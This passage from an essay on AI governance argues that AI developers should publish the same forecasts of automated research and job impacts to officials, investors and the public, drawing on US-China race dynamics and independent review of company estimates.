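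Secrecy from rivals is a weaker reason to keep a warning private than it first appears. A public date may encourage a race, but a rival government that never hears about the danger has no reason to be careful. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country would pause but the one behind it would sprint to catch up. The trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The article criticizes Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

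If that model is roughly right, companies should publish their evidence of danger even when they keep their methods secret. Chinese officials may suspect that an American company's warning is meant to get them to slow down alone. They would have more reason to believe an incident report that their own engineers could check.

Voters also have a stake, because some could lose their jobs to the systems Altman was describing to their senators. They were choosing a new Congress in November. Before voting, they could weigh Amodei's warning against Trump's reply, but they had no comparable chance to judge what OpenAI expected its new models to do to office work, though its head of global affairs had named that as a subject of the meetings.

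### One estimate for every audience

A developer can keep sensitive evidence private and still give everyone the same probabilities. In July, OpenAI could have left a half-page note with each office and posted it on its website that evening. The note could have included OpenAI's odds of building an automated researcher by March 2028, the share of office tasks it expected its models to handle by the end of 2027, and a reminder that the company was seeking approval for a release. Officials with security clearances could then have seen the test results behind the numbers.

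This would also protect the company. Private documents leak, as Anthropic's draft prospectus did, and a company whose private figure is higher than its public one will struggle to convince anyone that the difference was innocent. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so a private forecast of when it will automate its research could affect the share price, and the officials who heard it would know something important that shareholders didn't.

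Developers can tailor their explanations to each audience, since a labour department needs to know about jobs and an investor about revenue, but they should give every audience the same odds. If Anthropic puts the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 at 40%, it should give that figure in its prospectus, in a Senate office and in its chief executive's next essay.

A more serious objection is that a company may misstate an estimate that it knows will become public. Suppose its researchers think the chance is 45%, but its lawyers will only let it publish 25%. A rule that every audience must hear the same number could then leave officials worse informed than if they had heard the 45% figure in private.

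An evaluator inside the company could limit that damage by reviewing the researchers' estimates and stating publicly whether the official figure was close to the middle of them, without revealing who gave which estimate. METR did something similar when it judged that "roughly two" would have described Anthropic's acceleration better than the company's own public wording. Until such an arrangement exists, officials who meet a developer can at least ask for its odds in writing and ask whether it would object to their publishing the answer.
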